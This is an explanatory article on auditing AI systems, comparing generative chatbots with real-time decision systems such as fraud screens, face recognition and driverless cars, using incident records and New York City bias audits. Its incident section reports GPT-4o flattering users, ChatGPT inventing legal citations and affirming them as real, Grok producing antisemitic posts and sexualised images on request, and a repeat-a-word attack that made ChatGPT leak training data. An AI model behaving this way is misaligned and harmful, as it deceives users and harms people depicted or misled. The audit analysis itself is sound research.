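# Auditing generative models and real-time automated decision systems

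## What an audit is and how the two kinds of system differ

In an audit of an AI system, an auditor systematically gathers evidence about the system or the organisation behind it, judges that evidence against a stated standard, and reports the findings to others. Regulators use audits to check that a system complies with the law, companies use them to find faults before customers do, and researchers and journalists use them to inform the public. The idea comes from older fields such as financial accounting and workplace safety, where outsiders have long inspected firms.

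Generative models and automated decision systems pose different problems for an auditor. A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, produces open-ended content such as text, images or code in response to a request. An automated decision system (or decision system) turns data about a person, transaction or situation into a number or one of a fixed set of answers. It is real-time if its answer takes effect before a person could review it, usually within seconds or less. Examples include card-fraud screening, which passes or blocks a payment while the customer waits, and software that sets the price of a ride, picks the advertisement for a web page as it loads, or applies the brakes in a driverless car. Live face recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, is also real-time, at least until an alert reaches a person.

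### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's general handbook, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), describes auditing as obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to see how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. Anyone reading an audit therefore needs to know what was audited, against which criteria, on what evidence and by whom, and what the report concluded.

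An audit can examine a company as well as its software. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) distinguishes governance audits of the company that develops a model, model audits of the model before its release, and application audits of the products that others build on it. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website depends on all three, and a clean audit of the underlying model shows little about the chatbot itself.

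The audit criterion is the standard, rule or threshold against which the auditor judges the evidence. A well-known measure of fairness in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The US "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Often there is no agreed measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant in the US criminal courts is to reoffend. Both sides used the same data but applied different criteria. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same risk in each group.

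ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and verifiable. For AI systems, much of this evidence consists of logs that the system or its operator produced. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) distinguish who could have altered a record from what the record covers. A log that breaks off halfway is evidence about only the first half, even if it is authentic and tamper-proof.

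Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide the work of judging into verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which is measuring or characterising some property of the system or its maker. For example, an auditor would verify a bank's statement that it keeps its logs for five years, and evaluate its chatbot's error rate.

People disagree about how much of this an examination needs to count as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for examinations in which the auditor has formal access and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. A broader definition includes tests by outsiders, if they state a criterion and publish the result. The broader definition seems more useful, since the strict one would exclude ProPublica's work on COMPAS.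 But it has a drawback, because what people call AI audits often lack independent oversight, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of how people audit AI systems.

Auditors may be internal, hired or independent. They are usually labelled first-, second- and third-party, but authors define these labels differently. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party auditor is a contractor of the developer, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the developer. For ISO, a second-party audit is one that a customer or other interested party makes of a supplier. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that in most third-party audits of algorithms today the auditee pays the auditor, which would make those auditors second-party under the first definition. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone who paid the auditor. Payment matters, since *Outsider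 Oversight* (2022) points to clear precedents in which selection, payment or employment by the auditee compromised the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer to grade independence on a scale. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate firm that the auditee pays, and finally by an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access.

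### One card payment and one chatbot request

When a customer enters card details on a shop's website, the shop's payment processor sends a request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network forwards it to the bank that issued the card, and the bank's answer returns along the same route. According to Cross River's *card transaction flow*, a bank's guide for developers, this typically takes milliseconds. Fraud screens can run at several points on the route. Stripe, a payment processor, runs one called Radar, which can stop a payment before the request reaches the network. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023, reports that Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and answers in under 100 milliseconds.

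At the input step, an auditor could record those characteristics, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address or how many cards people have used from the same internet address. The auditor needs the values from that moment, because the count of cards can change later. The next step produces a score, which Stripe's documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, describes as ranging from 0 to 99. By default, 65 marks elevated risk and 75 marks high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments unless the shop changes the setting. The record of the action includes the risk level, the reason, whether Radar blocked or authorised the payment, and whether the request reached the card network. If the issuing bank declines the payment, Stripe adds the bank's response.

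The last item to record is the outcome label, which shows whether the decision was right. It may arrive weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the payment or the shop refunds it and marks it as fraudulent, or it may never arrive. A blocked payment never gets a label, because nobody disputes a purchase that did not happen. To measure its error rates despite this, Stripe modifies the reported score for a small subset of payments, presumably so that some payments the model would have stopped go through. An auditor working from the logs would want to know which scores were modified.

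Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about the conditions for a loan. The application adds standing instructions to the question, along with relevant passages it finds by searching the bank's documents (retrieval). The model then composes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely candidates (sampling). A filter may check the text before the customer reads it.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, list what an operator should keep from such a request, including an identifier for the request, the version of the standing instructions, the retrieved passages, and a digital fingerprint of the document collection that changes whenever a document does. An auditor would also want the model version, the sampling settings, the filter's result and the answer. Keeping all of this is feasible, but it is much harder to capture what the customer does next. If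 the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify, and they never apply, the bank's systems will have no record of the harm.

### How the two compare

A fraud screen outputs a number and one of a few actions, so an auditor can start counting results immediately. A chatbot can output almost any text, so someone has to read each answer and decide whether it is wrong before auditors can count errors. At scale, auditors use a judge model for this, which is a model that grades another model's outputs and can itself make mistakes.

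The two kinds of system also differ in repeatability. An auditor can check a single decision by running the stored input through the same version of the system again to see whether it gives the same result. If the stored inputs are complete, a fraud score should be unchanged. Paul and Nandy give two reasons why a chatbot's answer may not be. Sampling varies the wording, and sometimes the substance, from one call to the next. Retrieval also selects passages afresh for each request, so the model may receive different input even when the question is the same. Logging the passages addresses the variation from retrieval but not from sampling. An auditor of a generative model therefore mostly estimates how often something happens over many runs, while an auditor of a decision system can hope to establish what happened in one case.

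A fraud screen performs one task, but Mökander and colleagues stress that a single developer's generative model may serve many other firms for many purposes, which multiplies the ways it can fail. They adopt a typology by Weidinger and co-authors of six families of harm, including discrimination, leaks of private information and malicious use. It also becomes less clear whether the model's developer or the firm that adapted it is responsible for a failure.

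Real-time decision systems are harder to audit than generative models in one respect, because their decisions take effect immediately. Once a payment has failed or a car has braked, a reviewer can only examine the decision afterwards. A chatbot's answer normally has no effect until its reader acts on it, which gives the reader a chance to catch mistakes, but this safeguard is only as good as the reader's ability to spot them.

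Perhaps the largest practical difference is that payments get outcome labels, however late and incomplete, while for most chatbot answers no later fact shows whether the answer was right. These labels make it possible to estimate how many of a fraud system's blocks are mistakes. Stripe puts fraud at around 1 payment in 1,000 and says that its fraud system, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures describe the same traffic, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds, and Radar blocks about 1,000 good payments. Because fraud is so rare, about half of Radar's blocks would be mistakes even if it caught every fraud.

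People also encounter the two kinds of system differently. The cardholder did not choose the fraud screen, and a passer-by did not ask to be scanned by a face-recognition camera. A chatbot's user at least knows that the exchange took place and can keep a copy. But generative models also affect bystanders. Mökander and colleagues cite sexual images of a video streamer that others had generated and sold without her knowledge, and scams that imitate the voice of a relative in distress.

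### Four assumptions that generative systems break

Paul and Nandy, working from the text of the EU's AI Act, identify four assumptions that hold for conventional predictive software but fail for generative systems: outputs are bounded, results are repeatable, data is traceable, and decision boundaries are readable.

The comparison above covers the first two. Traceable data means that an auditor can establish what information shaped the system's behaviour. A large model's training text is far too big to document item by item, and the firm that deploys the model has usually never had that text and must rely on the developer's summary. The documents that a chatbot retrieves may change daily. Paul and Nandy imagine a credit chatbot whose rate of invented answers climbs from 4% to 9% after its operator rebuilds the document index, even though the model itself has not changed. This hypothetical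 case illustrates drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that can invalidate earlier findings. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit conclusion about a leading AI company's systems may become misleading within days or weeks.

A decision boundary is the point at which a system's decision changes, such as the step from 74 to 75 on Stripe's scale. Generated text has no such boundary, so if a chatbot treats two groups of customers differently, the difference may be in its tone, its hedging or how specific its advice is. An auditor has to decide how to measure these before testing for them.

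Real-time decision systems do not satisfy all four assumptions. Their outputs are bounded, but Radar's scores come from a deep neural network, and a Stripe engineer concedes that it is hard to explain why a transaction gets the score it does. An auditor can read the threshold but not how the model reached the score. Repeatability holds only if the operator stored every input and kept the old version of the model. The four assumptions best fit older, simpler software, and modern decision systems fall somewhere between that and a chatbot.

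### Outside and inside access

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on their access to the system. With outside access, also called black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With inside access, an auditor can also examine code, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data or internal records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) divide access more finely in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Vadlamani and colleagues list which auditors typically have which level.

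| Level | What the auditor reaches | What becomes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks | Outside researchers, civil society groups, users |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each next word | Attacks that use those probabilities | Trusted third-party auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the ability to retrain | Stronger attacks, study of mechanisms, search for dormant abilities | Internal teams, some regulators |
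| "Outside-the-box" | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Checks on data and methods | Internal teams; regulators and hired auditors in part |

The name of the last level is unfortunate, because the material lies inside the company; it counts as inside access.

An auditor with only outside access can still run a paired test, which sends inputs that differ in just one trait and compares the results. The auditor can also operate a simulated user, an account or program that behaves like a real customer, or try red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues are less confident, because a developer who knows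 the test questions can adjust the outputs on those questions and leave the flaw in place. They add that an outsider cannot study input and output filters apart from the rest of the system, so a chatbot's refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. These positions are compatible if outside access is necessary but not enough. Repeated querying is also easy mainly with generative models. Anyone can ask a chatbot a thousand questions, but testing a fraud screen from outside means attempting real payments.

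*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor model update and grey-box access for a significant jump in capability. In practice, more independent auditors tend to have less access. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) observes that internal auditors have privileged access to documents and data but face doubts about their independence, while third-party auditors may have only public data. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments of leading AI companies still rely on public information and publicly available products.

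### Where the categories overlap

Some systems are generative and also make decisions. Mastercard advertises generative components in *Decision Intelligence Pro*, which is used in approving card payments in real time. The parent product scores 143 billion transactions a year, according to a company release reproduced in FF News' *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen AI*, and the newer version takes under 50 milliseconds. It still outputs a single score, so for most audit purposes it remains a decision system, though a less transparent one. The two kinds overlap more when a generative model acts on its own text. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a purchasing agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without human approval between steps, and they contrast it with a classifier that scores an application for a person to decide. An auditor of the agent has to assess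 both open-ended behaviour and effects that nobody reviewed beforehand.

Speed is also a matter of degree. Some of the best-documented audits of decision systems concern tools that are automated but not strictly real-time, such as hiring software that ranks applicants for a recruiter, or COMPAS, whose scores inform a judge. These audits are good evidence on how to compare groups and choose a criterion, because the tools' outputs are as bounded as a fraud screen's, but they are weak evidence on questions of speed, because a person had time to overrule the software.

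## What incident records show about how each kind fails

An incident record describes one failure. It may be a regulator's order, a recall filing, a court ruling, a company's explanation, or a news report. Auditors often start with these records because they don't need the company's permission to read them. From the records, they list the system's failure modes, the distinct ways it goes wrong. The most useful records establish what caused the failure, how quickly it did damage, how many people or transactions it affected, and who discovered it.

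### Fast repeated error at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

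The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges until the original was filled. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was full, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once activated it. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The result was 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

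Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error between 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen lagged in heavy trading, did not display the firm's limits and could not stop orders. Engineers then worsened the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

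Some of Knight's safeguards had badly set thresholds. One limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It could not catch a flood of orders at nearly normal prices, and it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, which included all 212. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the total passed it. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares.

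A year earlier, Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule for brokers. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. An auditor who works from a company's list of controls can easily make the same mistake, because the list doesn't show which controls are missing.

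### Unequal errors and feedback loops

Knight's failure was obvious within minutes, partly because Knight itself was losing the money. The failure at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid lasted for years and harmed shoppers rather than the company. According to a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in December 2023, hundreds of Rite Aid stores used live face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to compare customers with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters. Staff who received an alert might follow the customer, search them or call the police.

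The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in largely Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It blamed poor-quality watchlist photographs and the company's failure to test the system's accuracy beforehand or track false matches afterwards. One photograph produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the country, too many places for one person to have visited. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

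A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs change the data it later receives. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that such loops can amplify bias once people start reacting to a system. The biologist Michael Eisen documented a simple, harmless case from 2011 on his blog. A seller on Amazon asked more than $23 million for a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. Eisen worked out that a rival's software set its price at 0.9983 times this seller's, and this seller's software responded with about 1.27 times the rival's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so at one round a day they doubled roughly every three days. An auditor who examined either seller alone would have found a pricing rule that was reasonable except that it had no upper limit.

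### Drift and misread situations on the road

Drift can come from a software update as well as from changes in a system's surroundings. In 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its cars might drive past stopped school buses. In its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo attributed the fault to software first released on August 20, 2025 and replaced on November 5. If that is right, a test in July would have missed the fault. The replacement may not have fixed it. NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report.

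Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 3,871 vehicles on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25.

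On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. The next day one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November.

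Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first fault is a badly set trade-off, much like a badly set threshold, and the second is a failure of perception. Waymo did not state in the filing how much each contributed, and the November incidents suggest that the June update only partly fixed the problem. As in the Knight incident, one software fault can cause many errors. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a single fault can send seven of them into the same roadworks, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one mistake.

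### How generative models fail

Much of the public record on generative models consists of court papers, companies' own explanations and users' screenshots. The best-known case of fabricated facts is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real and had received the answer that it was. A language model can write text in the form of a citation without looking anything up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in June the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed hundreds of similar cases in a database.

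Flattery is harder to spot, because the person who receives it may be pleased. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after it had reached a large share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but, as at Knight, nobody treated the warning as an alarm, and OpenAI released the update without a specific test for flattery.

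Generative models are also sensitive to the wording of their inputs, including the standing instructions that operators give them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI attributed this to obsolete code, active for 16 hours, that had given the chatbot extra instructions, such as to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The underlying model had not changed. An auditor who had tested only the model would have missed the cause, just as one who had tested only Knight's new code would have missed Power Peg.

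Most failures caused by a model's sensitivity to wording never appear in incident records. If a chatbot gives a worse answer to a clumsily phrased question, the user can't know what answer a better phrasing would have produced.

Leaks of private data can come from the model or from the software around it. In March 2023, a bug in a software library used by ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI could give that figure because it knew which accounts had been active. Later that year, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data, including personal contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The operator has no list of the people affected by that kind of leak, who are unlikely to find out unless somebody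 tells them.

Grok was involved again in a case of misuse in January 2026, when users of X asked it to undress people in photographs, including some children. It often complied in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature in mid-January, after regulators in several countries intervened.

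People noticed those images quickly because Grok posted them publicly. Voice scams, which have cost thousands of people millions of dollars according to Mökander and colleagues, are harder to trace. The provider of the voice software sees what may look like an ordinary request for audio, and the victim receives only a phone call, so neither has the whole record.

### Traces and first witnesses

These failures leave different traces, and different people tend to notice them first.

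| Failure mode | Typical trace | Who tends to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision systems** | | |
| Fast repeated error | A burst of near-identical actions that no longer match the incoming requests | The operator, if it is losing money |
| Badly set threshold | An alarm that never sounds or sounds constantly | The operator, often after a loss |
| Unequal error rates | More false alarms for one group, visible only after somebody compares groups | People wrongly stopped, then journalists or regulators |
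| Feedback loop | Outputs that climb or narrow steadily with no outside cause | An outsider who sees an absurd result |
| Drift | Errors that begin with a software release or a change in surroundings | People affected, or the operator's monitoring staff |
| Misread situation | Video and sensor logs of the same mistake in similar places | Police, bystanders or the operator |
| **Generative models** | | |
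| Fabricated facts | A reference that leads nowhere | A reader with a reason to check |
| Sensitivity to wording | Different answers to equivalent questions | Usually nobody, unless a tester looks for it |
| Flattery | Good user ratings alongside poor advice | Users who compare screenshots |
| Leaked private data | One person's details in another person's output | The recipient, seldom the owner |
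| Harmful content | The output itself | Users |
| Misuse | A fake image or call, and ordinary-looking requests in the provider's logs | The victim |

In a handful of prominent cases, operators seem to have noticed failures quickly when they bore the loss themselves, and otherwise often learned of them from outsiders. This pattern may not hold generally, but it fits Vadlamani and colleagues' argument that no single party can see everything, since outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests may miss.

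### Missing denominators and quiet harms

Incident records show that a failure is possible, and sometimes why it happened, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because they don't count the occasions on which the system could have failed. Charlotin's hundreds of cases come from an unknown number of court filings written with AI. If the count doubles in a year, the models may have become worse, more lawyers may be using them, or more judges may be checking filings.

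The records also over-represent failures that somebody had a reason to look for. Opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes such as an invented citation in a court brief, but the same citation in an internal memo might never be noticed.

Even in the Knight case, few of the other investors affected can have known why their prices changed. The firm's unwanted trades made up over 20% of the volume in 75 stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. It could work this out because exchanges record every trade, but no comparable public record exists of what chatbots tell people.

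Some harms rarely produce an incident. The six families of harm that Mökander and colleagues adopt include social stereotypes, misplaced trust in systems that seem human, and environmental damage from computing. These harms build up slowly or are spread thinly across many people, so an auditor who listed failure modes from incident records alone would probably miss them.

Another weakness of incident records is that the company at fault often supplies the stated cause. The SEC's order on Knight is stronger evidence than Waymo's or xAI's explanation of its own failure because the SEC investigated Knight from outside.

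### Waymo's freeway failures and its crash statistics

Waymo is a useful test of these limits because it publishes crash figures with a denominator, miles driven. On its website, it compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over that distance, its cars had about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%.

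Waymo produced this comparison itself. It counts its crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it supplies the mileage. The human figures come from police reports and state traffic data for the same cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* used an earlier version of the method and covered 56.7 million miles.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be smaller. If Waymo adjusts by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

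Outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 81% for injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall result varied by city: Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

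The institute's study covered only about 50 million driverless miles, and its researchers acknowledged two limits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Driverless taxis often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving safer. And Waymo did no driverless freeway driving during the study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The researchers also had to classify crashes by hand from written descriptions, which the study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as incidents multiply.

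Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on city streets. They have little bearing on the freeway failures, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so when a car drives at speed through a closed lane without hitting anyone, those miles count as crash-free. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November construction incidents, and the school-bus violations had caused no collisions either, according to its 2025 filing, so the comparison would not count any of these failures.

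The lack of reported collisions is limited evidence of safety. Waymo and the California regulator have described at least 16 entries into freeway construction zones, 13 in April and May and three in November, and their published accounts mention no collisions. If each entry had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, 16 entries without one would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of up to 17% per entry (0.83 to the 16th power is about 0.05). The real uncertainty is greater because the entries were not independent: seven happened on one day and probably shared a cause.

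The sixteen freeway incidents would be alarming if Waymo's cars had encountered 100 closures in that time, but much less so if they had encountered 100,000. To judge the rate, an auditor would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly, and ideally how often human drivers make the same mistake. The recall filing gives none of these figures, though Waymo's driving logs could probably supply the first two.

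## What records of past decisions show

Unlike incident records, a log of decisions includes the occasions when nothing went wrong. An operator can store a row of data each time its system approves, blocks or ranks someone, and an auditor can count those rows. To get the log, the auditor needs the operator's cooperation or a legal power to demand it. What the auditor can establish depends on which fields the operator kept.

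### What the log has to contain

| Field | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood at the time | Replay the decision; compare people with similar data |
| Score | See how close each case was to the threshold; work out the effect of a different threshold |
| Threshold | Separate a change in the model from a change in the operator's settings |
| Model version | Avoid averaging the results of two different systems |
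| Final action, and any human override | Measure what happened to the person, not just what the software recommended |
| Later outcome | Count mistakes |
| The person's group, such as sex or race | Compare groups |

If rejections double in March and the log doesn't record the threshold, the auditor can't tell whether the model began to score people lower or somebody raised the threshold. Outcomes and demographic data are usually the hardest fields to obtain, because outcomes arrive late or never and many operators don't ask people for their race or sex. Before calculating anything, the auditor should compare the number of rows with an independent count, such as the number of applications received, since unlogged decisions could distort every rate.

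### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system approves or advances. Auditors can calculate it without knowing what happened to people after the decision. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio, their rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. That is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

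With groups this small, chance alone could explain the gap. The usual calculation of uncertainty takes the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100), or about 0.158. Converted back, this gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that strongly favours men and with one that slightly favours women.

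With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and unchanged selection rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor could then rule out equal selection rates, but still couldn't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. Even if the measured ratio were 0.75, with half the men advancing, the auditor would need about 2,500 people in each group for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

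These intervals matter if the auditor wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general. If the auditor only wants to know what happened to these 200 people, the ratio was 0.8, with no sampling error.

A selection rate also does not show whether the right people advanced. If a tool chose the best men but picked women at random, its impact ratio would still be 1 as long as it advanced equal shares of each.

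### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also publish a summary on its website. Most of these tools advise recruiters rather than make decisions in real time, but their outputs are as easy to count as those of a fraud screen.

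The law prescribes a measure but no criterion for judging the results, so readers tend to fall back on the four-fifths rule. Employers need not take any specific action if the results look bad, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

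Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can mislead because few employers advance exactly half of applicants. If equal numbers of men and women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

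To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't see how they weigh the output. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

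A log of human overrides would help show how much a tool influenced decisions. If recruiters followed the tool's recommendation in 99% of cases, an employer would have trouble arguing that it was a minor factor. That rate wouldn't prove the tool had a major influence, because recruiters might have reached the same view on their own first.

### What 116 bias audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites, and comparing lists with other researchers. Some employers or auditors had replaced the previous audit with the new year's at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. One report still disappeared before they could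 check its data.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and job. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap is suggestive at best.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the smaller collection by Wright and colleagues, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These figures are roughly consistent, because a full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits with all 23 ratios would have at least one that did. Some of those low ratios would be flukes in small groups, which is a good reason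 to publish intervals along with the ratios.

The larger problem is the source of the data. About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Auditors may pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. According to DCWP's guide, an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling makes sense for a small firm with few applicants, but it can hide what one employer is doing. Suppose one company's settings advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6, while other companies advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and every company in the pool could post that figure, including the one whose own ratio is 0.6. Readers of the real audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

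Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of tools from the vendor HireVue, seem to share some underlying analyses. Pooled data may be an innocent explanation, but treating these audits as independent confirmations that the tools were fair would count the same evidence several times.

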